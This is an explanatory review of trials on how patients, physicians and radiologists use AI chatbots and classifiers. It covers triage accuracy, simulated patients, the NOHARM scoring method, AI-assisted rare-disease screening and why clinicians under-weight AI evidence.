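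Random variation in the models' answers seems to explain little of the accuracy gap between users and the AI alone. Given the same complete text each time, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of attempts, so random variation cannot have lowered accuracy by more than about five percentage points. Their answers changed much more when users described the same case differently. It is hard to tell how much of that change is due to the models, since the descriptions may differ in important facts or only in wording.

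The loss of at least 34 points after the model's reply isn't quite under-reliance, because these users had to choose from a short list that was mostly wrong, whereas an optometrist who rejected the glaucoma model's advice was rejecting a single recommendation. The scoring also made the users' choices look worse than they were. A user who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%, and some participants may have taken a suggestion seriously without writing it down.

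The disposition is a better guide to what would have happened to a patient, and the gap there was much smaller, averaging a little over 12 points. GPT-4o's users were more than 20 points less accurate than the model alone, while the gap for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance. Bean and colleagues tracked conditions through the conversations but not dispositions, so we can't tell how much of this gap came from bad input and how much from ignored advice. GPT-4o alone was 16 points more accurate than Llama 3 alone, but this advantage had little effect on people's decisions, and neither model's users chose the right disposition significantly more often than the control group.

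### Was "AI alone" a fair comparison?

When tested alone, the models received a complete account of the case, written by doctors, with some irrelevant details included. No patient asking a chatbot for help at home supplies such an account, so the models reached 94.9% under conditions that don't occur in that setting.

A fairer figure for AI alone would be the chatbot's conclusion after a conversation with the same person. For identifying conditions, the nearest available figure is how often the models mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. By that measure, the performance gap is at least 31 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, instead of at least 56 to 65. Letting the chatbot make the final judgement could at most close the smaller gap. Closing the rest would require the chatbot to get better information from users.

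Real patients might do better or worse than the participants at giving the chatbot the relevant facts. The participants had all of these facts in writing, and many still left some out. People who are actually ill have no written description to consult, and may also be frightened or in pain. But they can say exactly where it hurts and answer follow-up questions that a vignette doesn't cover.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

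Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 questions from one such collection, MedQA, choosing questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their vignettes. They then compared each model's score with how well people did when using the same model. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, which is unsurprising because the tasks are so different. More importantly, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching vignette.

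An exam question gives all the facts needed to answer it, in clinical language, and lists the possible answers. It therefore tests what the model knows about gallstones, but not whether the model would find out that the pain is in the upper right abdomen. The comparison is rough, however, because only six of the questions were about tinnitus and only ten were about subarachnoid haemorrhage.

Simulated patients should do better, because they have to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. They gave it the vignette, told it to use lay language and short messages, and let it consult each of the three models before it answered the same two questions as the human participants.

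| | Model alone | Simulated patients | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right disposition about as often as the models alone. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that nothing is lost when a patient describes the case in conversation. (GPT-4o may have used its own medical knowledge, despite the instruction that it had none.)

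The simulation was also a poor predictor of which cases people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, the simulated patients' dispositions were either all right or all wrong over ten attempts, while human answers varied. When the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a vignette, human participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For conditions, the two scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten vignettes, but a useful test would have produced a much stronger relationship.

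Research on customer-service tasks, outside medicine, suggests a reason. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared LLMs playing customers with real people. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and cooperated patiently when the AI agent made mistakes. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

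Newer LLMs still differ from humans when they play patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (November 2026) compared patients played by several LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with patients played by humans in consultations about respiratory illness. The LLMs reproduced the clinical content fairly accurately but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. That accuracy may be a flaw in a safety test, because real users often leave out clinical details. The humans in the comparison were also playing patients, so even a perfect match would not show that the LLMs behaved like members of the public with a worrying symptom.

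### A symptom-checker app that helped and a chatbot that did not

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 trial in which 600 people in Germany saw advice without conversing with a chatbot. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app that asks a series of set questions, and chose again.

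The researchers obtained the advice themselves. They pasted the whole description into ChatGPT and asked how urgent the case was. For Ada, three people entered the symptoms independently, and the researchers used the majority result. Participants saw only the results screen, so they could not have caused a bad answer by leaving something out.

| Right disposition | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
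|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada's users improved by 11 points, and ChatGPT's users did not. Everyone judged the same case twice, so some people could have changed their answers just by reconsidering, but both groups had the same chance to reconsider.

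Most of Ada's benefit came from self-care cases. The published percentages imply that about 122 people in its group had one, and that they account for about 29 of the group's 34 additional correct answers. Before seeing any advice, most of these people had planned to see a doctor unnecessarily. Ada's advice led some of them to stay at home instead, but nearly two-thirds of those with a self-care case still answered incorrectly.

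ChatGPT's advice did change some decisions. Of the 50 people who changed their answer, 39 chose more urgent care. The same calculation suggests that its group gained about five correct answers in emergencies and three in non-emergency cases that needed a doctor, but lost about ten in self-care cases. A safety regulator might still prefer the chatbot because more of its users recognised emergencies after seeing the advice. However, the emergency results come from only about 22 people in each group, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant.

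HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, which reports on research at Kopka's university, TU Berlin, points out that a chatbot that mostly tells people to seek medical advice has little effect on their decisions. Most of the German participants with minor symptoms already intended to seek it. The Oxford participants erred towards seeking too little care, probably in part because their cases included emergencies such as a pulmonary embolism and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, while about 40% of the German participants had a case that needed no professional care.

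Ada's users were still about six points less accurate than Ada alone, which gave the right disposition for 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in the researchers' earlier tests. Ada's success also does not extend to symptom checkers in general, since Kopka and colleagues chose it because it was one of the best. In Kopka's review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for apps, 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The review recommends judging each tool for its particular use and users.

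### What a structured interview can add

The German trial showed that Ada's conclusions were more useful to people than ChatGPT's. But the researchers entered the symptoms, so the trial could not show whether Ada's questions get more information from people than an open chat does.

The researchers' interviews with 24 other people, who used the systems themselves, suggest why. Participants liked Ada's estimates of how common each diagnosis was among people with similar symptoms, and missed them in ChatGPT's answers. One participant felt sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others who faced too much information, or advice that contradicted their own view, decided to see a doctor quickly because they could not resolve it themselves. A single recommended action with a probability leaves users less to sort out than several paragraphs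 of possibilities, and the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy in that sorting.

An interview can also bring out details that the user would otherwise omit. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of a vague description that could call for either self-care or emergency care. The person needs emergency help immediately if they also have weakness on one side of the body, but brief self-care advice might be enough if they had only skipped a meal and soon felt better. Someone who doesn't know that one-sided weakness matters may not mention it unless the chatbot asks.

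Chatbots have tended not to ask follow-up questions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested ten vignettes in September 2025. The NHS's online symptom checker asked between 8 and 22 questions in seven of them and flagged the other three as emergencies on its first page. ChatGPT asked one question in one vignette, and Gemini asked none. Questions were less necessary than they would be with a real user, because the chatbots received each whole vignette at once.

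*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of having a chatbot question people about their real symptoms. The Google researchers recruited users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. A total of 13,917 people completed a conversation. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions for an interview, let the user lead. Two asked the questions that medical students learn, such as where the symptom is, when it started, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

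Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, which counted as correct if the top five included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a clinician. All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by an average of 27.57%. The versions with standard medical questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the chatbot ask questions therefore seems to matter more than having it follow a fixed script.

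The researchers also gave the conversations to clinicians with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot's. This is a fairer version of the AI-alone comparison because the clinicians and the chatbot worked from the same incomplete patient accounts. It still favoured the chatbot a little, since the clinicians could not ask questions. The correct answers also relied on participants' reports, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis.

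People do not seem to mind when a chatbot asks them questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context first. Participants rated the version that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. However, people may rate a conversation highly even if it ends in the wrong advice.

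Neither Google study recorded where people decided to seek care. *SymptomAI* shows that an interview can reduce how much information users fail to give the model, but its users might have ignored or misread the better list as often as the Oxford participants did theirs.

### What newer models might change

No published trial seems to have measured how accurately members of the public make triage decisions with a model released in 2026. The Oxford and German trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit.

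Their own results give some reason for doubt, since GPT-4o's large advantage over Llama 3 did not measurably improve its users' dispositions. But none of the three chatbots had instructions to interview people or to finish with one clear recommendation. A current model that did both could change the result even if its medical knowledge were no better than GPT-4o's. To find out, researchers would need to randomise people between an ordinary chatbot, one that conducts an interview, and their usual sources. They would also need to record both the chatbot's and the user's disposition at the end of each conversation, to distinguish a badly informed chatbot from a user who didn't take its advice.

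## Generalist physicians using a chatbot on specialist questions

Physicians should get more out of a chatbot than members of the public do, since they know which facts to give it and can often recognise a bad answer. In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 50 physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 still in residency, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024. One group could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources such as reference websites, and the other had only the conventional resources. The physicians completed an average of 5.2 written cases each. Graders scored their final diagnosis and their reasoning, including the findings they gave for and against each possibility.

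Physicians' median score was 76.3% with GPT-4 and 73.7% without it. The adjusted difference was 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.6, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none. GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 points higher than physicians without it, and therefore about 14 points higher than physicians with it. The 15.5-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 29 points.

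One proposed explanation was that the physicians had little practice writing prompts for an LLM. But Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports a later GPT-4 trial, on managing patients' care, in which physicians scored significantly higher with the chatbot than without it, and about as well as the chatbot alone. With the chatbot, fewer of their answers could have caused mild-to-moderate harm (3.7%, compared with 5.3%), though the share that could have caused severe harm was nearly the same. They also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, whereas the GPT-4 users in the first trial were, if anything, faster than the other group. Perhaps the physicians in the later trial read the advice more closely, or perhaps it is easier to add a suggestion to a management plan than to give up a favourite diagnosis.

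### From requests for specialist advice to 100 cases

The NOHARM study, first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, tested a much newer model on questions based on ones physicians had asked in electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In these consultations, a primary care physician sends a written question about a patient, and a specialist reviews the patient's chart and replies in writing. Most concern outpatient problems that are puzzling but not urgent.

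The researchers started with 16,399 consultations and narrowed them to 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians chose 149 candidate cases from ten of the most frequently consulted specialties, such as cardiology and neurology. They changed ages, lab values and other non-essential details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and a single objection excluded a case. The final set has ten cases from each specialty.

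Next, to list what a physician might do in each case, the researchers asked eight LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations. The models produced 17,278 recommendations, and the researchers merged similar ones to leave 4,249, or about 42 per case. A recommendation might be a blood test, a course of tablets or an immediate visit to the emergency department.

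Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a physician should recommend the option, and 3 or less means they should not. The further the rating is from 5, the greater the potential harm from making the wrong choice.

| Rating | Error | Potential harm | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 1 | Leaving out a 9, or recommending a 1 | Severe | 24 |
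| 8 or 2 | Leaving out an 8, or recommending a 2 | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 or 3 | Leaving out a 7, or recommending a 3 | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | None (the benefit is uncertain) | – | 1/3 |

### How the score combines wrong actions with missing ones

Physicians and AI systems both answer a case by writing a plan in their own words. An LLM grader works out which of the rated options the plan contains, and its judgements agree with physicians' about as closely as physicians' agree with one another. Two quantities follow:

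precision = weight of the appropriate actions in the plan / weight of all the rated actions in the plan

recall = weight of the appropriate actions in the plan / weight of all the appropriate actions for the case

Recommending something harmful lowers precision, and leaving out something useful lowers recall. The severity-weighted F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

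Suppose a case has five appropriate actions, all rated 8. An AI's plan includes four of them and one action rated 2, so its precision, recall, and F1 are all 80%. A physician's plan includes three of the five and nothing inappropriate, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is 60% and its F1 is 75%.

Under a safety rule, a plan with a severe error, whether a harmful action or a critical omission, scores zero for the whole case.

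Across 20 LLMs and four specialised clinical tools, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, and the worst system made a potentially severe error in 24.6% of cases. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool ranked first, with an F1 of 86.15% and a severe-error rate of 2.9%. A control answer that only reassured the patient's physician could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

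### Where physicians using GPT-5.4 lost the benefit

In the randomised part of the study, 101 fully trained US physicians in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice each wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order. This gave 606 plans, 202 in each arm. Because every physician worked in all three arms, differences in skill between physicians can't explain differences between arms.

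Assigning physicians GPT-5.4 significantly improved their plans, but many AI systems working alone still scored higher. The comparison with AI alone is fairer here than it was for the Oxford participants, who worked from imagined symptoms, because the models were given the kind of question a primary care physician would type, and the physicians worked from the same cases under nearly the same instructions.

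Some of the benefit was lost because physicians often did not use the AI. They messaged the chatbot about 220 of the 404 plans (54%) for which it was available. The researchers compared physicians' recommendations with GPT-5.4's for 75 of the 101 physicians, which suggests that as many as a quarter never consulted it.

Physicians in the third arm could also use other AI tools, which the 54% does not count. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, reports that physicians used its product for 22.3% of the plans in that arm and other outside chatbots for 19.8% (OpenEvidence, 2026).

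The researchers also compared plans by whether the physician had used AI. Physicians who declined it missed much of the benefit. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between study arms because physicians chose when to use AI. Those who used it may have done so on harder cases or been more skilled to begin with.

When physicians did use the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages and a median of one, so at least half of the chats had no follow-up question. The number of messages was almost uncorrelated with the plan's F1 score (−0.07), but physicians may have asked more about cases they found difficult, which would hide any benefit of longer chats.

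A second loss came after GPT-5.4 had answered, when physicians frequently left out actions that it had suggested and that the raters considered clearly appropriate. This is under-reliance, but the physicians may not have decided to reject those actions. A physician who skims a long answer and copies the first few points leaves out the rest without judging it.

### Why merging the two plans would have beaten both

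Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. The NOHARM researchers calculated that plans combining the physicians' own recommendations with the AI's valuable ones would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as the physicians had used it.

The five-action example shows how this can happen. Suppose the physician's three actions include the one the AI missed. The merged plan then contains all five appropriate actions and the AI's one inappropriate action. The plan's recall is 100%, its precision is 83%, and its F1 is 91%, compared with an F1 of 80% for the AI and 75% for the physician.

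Complementarity should therefore be easier to achieve in a management plan than in a referral decision, because two people can combine their incomplete lists into one plan. If they disagree about how soon a patient should see a specialist, they have to pick one answer, and the better-informed person may lose the argument.

But nobody in the trial produced these combined plans. The researchers knew from the ratings which of the AI's recommendations were valuable, while a physician at work would have to tell the valuable ones from the harmful ones. A physician who added everything would also order more tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. NOHARM's raters were told to ignore cost, and many wasteful actions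 fell into the uncertain category, where they hardly affect the score.

### Having a second AI review the first

An AI reviewer can easily read all of a long answer. The NOHARM study tested three arrangements, in which a model revised its own plan, a second model revised the first model's plan, or one model combined plans that several others had written independently. The best arrangements scored higher than the individual general-purpose models in them.

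Adding a reviewer made some combinations do worse, because the order of the models and their relative strength both mattered. In all of the top-scoring arrangements, GPT-5.5, a very strong model, wrote the final version. A weak reviewer can damage a good plan, just as a clinician can override good advice.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in rare diseases. The system, also called RareLens, sends a case to several LLMs and uses a trained algorithm to weigh their answers. In screening for rare disease, it was right on 47% to 74% of the cases that each individual model got wrong. Averaging the models' answers or taking the most common one worked less well on every task, so most of the system's skill came from how it weighted the models on each case.

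Neither result shows that AI review can replace physician review. The NOHARM comparison used a checklist that LLMs had drafted, so if all the models overlooked the same useful action, neither the first AI nor its reviewer would have lost points for missing it. The NOHARM researchers nevertheless expect health systems to move towards clinicians auditing AI systems instead of checking every output, and they see AI reviewers as a way to monitor for harm at that scale.

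### How much of the gap could come from writing less

Physicians may think of an action but leave it out of a written plan. The NOHARM paper acknowledges that its grader may count an action as missing when the plan implied it. A physician who writes "start a statin" may assume that someone will recheck the patient's cholesterol, whereas a chatbot usually includes the recheck in its plan.

This can lower the score a lot. In the five-action example, a physician who thought of all five actions but wrote down three would score 75% instead of 100%. If one of the unwritten actions was critical, the score for the case would be zero.

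Longer answers also have higher recall because they mention more things. The researchers corrected for this by penalising answers above 1,573 characters, about 250 words. But the penalty doesn't help a physician who writes only 80 words, and recall still rose with length after the correction. A physician answering questions about six imaginary patients for a study has little reason to write a full page on each, while a chatbot can do so in seconds.

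The scoring may also have favoured the AI because eight models drafted the list of options. A physician who proposed a sensible action that wasn't on the list got no credit for it. GPT-5.4 was more likely to suggest listed actions, since four of the eight models were earlier OpenAI models. Physicians rated every option, so a bad idea could not count as good just because a model had proposed it, but the models still largely determined how many good ideas a complete plan had to contain.

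These problems mainly affect the comparison between physicians and AI alone. The comparison between physicians with and without GPT-5.4 is more reliable, because the same physicians wrote under the same rules in both conditions. Even there, a physician could have gained points by copying a fuller list from the chatbot without changing any decision they would have made for a real patient. The researchers showed that the length penalty and the rule on severe errors barely change how the AI systems rank, but that is little evidence about how these rules affect the score gap between a chatbot and a busy person typing notes.

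The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians left useful advice out of their plans, but much weaker evidence of how far their clinical judgement fell short of the AI's. Physicians may have overlooked some of the missing actions, thought others too obvious to write down, and considered and rejected others. Asking them to tick which of the rated options they would order would separate the overlooked actions from the obvious ones. The earlier GPT-4 trial has a milder version of the same weakness, because its graders could only credit reasoning that physicians had written out.

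### RareLens: a gap that brief notes can't explain

In the first stage of the RareLens experiment, physicians simply judged whether a patient might have a rare disease. They could not lose points by writing too little, but when using the AI they still did worse than the AI alone.

Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals took part. The 1,287 cases came from past patients, 371 of whom had a rare disease. Each case had several stages in sequence, from a warning at the first visit to diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. A case counted as a full success only if every stage was correct. Physicians assessed each case on their own before they saw the AI's output.

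| Share of the 371 rare cases | RareLens alone | Physicians with RareLens | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as possibly rare at the first visit | 78.4% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| Also diagnosed correctly at the first visit | 52.3% | 32.4% | 7.0% |
| Right at every stage | 21.3% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

The last row corresponds to about 79 patients for RareLens, 37 for assisted physicians and 3 for unaided physicians. The ratios are large partly because a case missed at the first visit counted as a failure from then on, so modest differences at each stage multiplied. RareLens recognised 1.4 times as many rare cases as the assisted physicians, but was right at every stage 2.1 times as often. In a clinic, a physician who missed a rare disease at the first visit might still suspect it when the test results came back.

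The first row is a better guide to how the physicians used the advice. RareLens helped them recognise many more rare cases with hardly any increase in false alarms. After seeing its output, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong initial screening judgements and abandoned only 7.3% of their right ones. RareLens will have shared some of the errors they didn't correct, since it missed 22% of the rare cases itself.

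Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have distrusted advice that conflicted with their own view, or anchored on the assessment they had already made, but they did not measure either. Rare diseases may make both more likely, because the AI is most useful when it proposes something the physician has never seen and finds implausible. The researchers also cite earlier work in which collaboration went better when the AI gathered and organised the information before the clinician reviewed it. A trial that randomised physicians to see the AI's work either before or after making their own assessment could show whether committing to an answer first was the problem.

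### When physicians stop opening the tool

Participants in these trials had agreed to spend time on written cases, while emergency physicians with a full waiting room have less reason to open another program. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several LLMs. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system.

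The advice seems to have been good. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But adoption fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the system by 28%. If that rate held, a physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight.

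Yesil blames fatigue and the extra effort of using the software. That is plausible, but the novelty may also have worn off over the four weeks, and physicians near the end of a shift may have had fewer new decisions to make. Any loss of interest was not uniform, since the odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Selective use could be sensible if physicians can tell which patients they need help with. However, the unaided physicians in the RareLens experiment missed nearly two-thirds of the rare cases, and a physician who doesn't suspect anything unusual has no reason to consult the system.

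Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither result measures whether the physicians made better decisions, but low use limits the possible improvement. If an AI adviser raises accuracy by 10 percentage points whenever a physician uses it, and physicians use it for 30% of their patients, accuracy across the department rises by 3 points.

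## Radiologists and the weight given to AI evidence

In an earlier experiment, radiologists saw an AI's predictions and moved their own answers towards them, but on average became no more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The paper first appeared in 2023 and introduced this explanation for why AI-assisted clinicians fall short of the AI alone.

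### Four versions of the same task

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray plus an AI's predictions, the X-ray plus the patient's clinical history, and all three. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several medical conditions.

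The clinical history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. This information can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient's X-ray only once. To compare how the same person read the same X-ray with and without AI, the researchers had another 33 read 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it.

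For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who also saw the patient's history, and a condition counted as present if these five gave it an average probability above 50%. The main measure of error was the difference between a radiologist's probability and the reference standard, so a radiologist who gave 30% for a condition that was present had an error of 0.70. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

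### The history helped, but the AI's predictions did not

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating patients with a condition from those without it. Statistically combining CheXpert's predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

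Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their answers 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their error. It also made them about 4% slower.

Radiologists' average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Extra evidence would not reduce the average accuracy of someone who combined it correctly with what they already knew.

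Since the reference standard is the opinion of an expert panel, a radiologist who noticed something the panel missed would be marked wrong. But the results held when Agarwal and colleagues used other standards, including one limited to cases where the panel's view was clear. The participants also performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so they were probably making a normal effort.

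### How to combine two pieces of evidence

Odds make the correct calculation simple. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. If the pieces are independent, the rule is:

final odds = prior odds × clinician's likelihood ratio × AI's likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, so the prior odds of disease are 1. A clinician's reading favours "no disease" by 3 to 1, and an independent AI signal favours disease by 9 to 1. The final odds of disease are 1 × 1/3 × 9 = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

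Now suppose the clinician discounts the AI by raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 0.285. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.9, and the final odds are about 0.62, a probability of 38%. The clinician wrongly concludes that the patient probably doesn't have the disease. With this discount, the AI's evidence would have to favour disease by more than 47 to 1 to change the clinician's mind.

A clinician with a 38% estimate might still make the right decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the recommendations that radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. A clinician with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three. Discounting the AI therefore does the most damage when the clinician's own evidence against the disease is strong, or when both kinds of error are equally bad.

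### When both signals come from the same image

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is wrong if the clinician and the AI respond to the same features. If both favour disease by 3 to 1 because of the same shadow on the X-ray, the correct odds are still 3 to 1. A clinician who multiplies them gets 9 to 1 by counting the shadow twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

The overlap is usually partial, and Kong and colleagues give a formula for this case. When the clinician and the AI are equally accurate, the formula simplifies to raising each likelihood ratio to the power of 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has. The table applies this to the 3-to-1 example.

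| Share of the AI's evidence the clinician already has | Correct odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Half | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| All | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A clinician who ignores the overlap but also underweights the AI, by raising its odds to the power of 0.285, would arrive at 4.1 to 1. At an overlap of one half, this is almost exactly right because the two errors cancel out. They don't cancel out when the clinician and the AI disagree. Suppose the clinician's reading favours "no disease" by 3 to 1, the AI's output favours disease by 9 to 1, and the overlap is again one half. The correct odds are about 2 to 1 for disease, but a clinician who makes both errors arrives at 1.6 to 1 against.

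Overlap can reverse the meaning of an AI's prediction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a patient a 40% chance of having it. By itself, this is evidence for the condition, since it is well above 10%. But if the radiologist has already seen an obvious shadow that would normally lead the AI to give 80%, then 40% is surprisingly low and should make the radiologist less confident. A radiologist who ignores the overlap becomes more confident instead.

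The radiologists seem to have made this mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

### Measuring the two errors

Agarwal and colleagues adapted a standard economic model of how people update their beliefs:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

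A correct user has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, whether the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's or overlaps with it. If it overlaps, the AI's likelihood ratio must include only what the AI adds to the radiologist's reading. The researchers estimated *b* and *d* from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI.

In the version of the model that fitted best, radiologists ignored the overlap, giving their own reading almost full weight (*d* = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter (*b* = 0.26). A version that assumed they fully accounted for the overlap gave *b* = 0.53, but it fitted the data much worse and could not explain why middling predictions made radiologists less accurate. Counting evidence twice can make a person worse off than they would be without it, while giving good evidence too little weight only reduces its benefit.

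The researchers also grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would distort the AI's evidence. A minus sign means error fell when the AI's prediction was available.

| Ignoring the overlap makes the AI's evidence look | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
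| Opposite to what it is | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

When the rows are weighted by their shares, the radiologists' average error hardly changed, while the ideal user's would have fallen by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Some of the ideal user's improvement may come from correcting the radiologists' poorly calibrated probabilities rather than from the AI, because the researchers fitted the ideal user's estimates to the reference standard.

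The explanation is well supported, but it is a model, and its best version predicts the direction of the changes in the table better than their size. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance. They also don't claim to know why radiologists gave the AI so little weight. The radiologists may have had mistaken beliefs about the AI, or made errors in reasoning from accurate beliefs.

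### Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists can't combine the evidence well, a hospital could assign each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If missed findings are extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

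The division of cases depends on the probability the AI assigns to a finding. The AI is more accurate than AI-assisted radiologists when it is confident that the finding is absent, and radiologists are more accurate when the AI is uncertain. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, the best plan would instead have them work with the AI on many more cases.

These shares apply to a classifier from 2019, and a better one would probably handle more of the cases. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read X-rays the same way if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy ones. They might expect disease more often, or work more carefully.

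### Which radiologists gain from the AI

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI on the two main findings. Yu and colleagues (2024), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, analysed 140 of the same radiologists and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and their improvement with AI on another. Using the same patients for both would make the weakest radiologists appear to gain the most, even if the AI were useless. A radiologist who does unusually badly on a set of X-rays by chance will look weak, and will probably do better on the same X-rays the second time.

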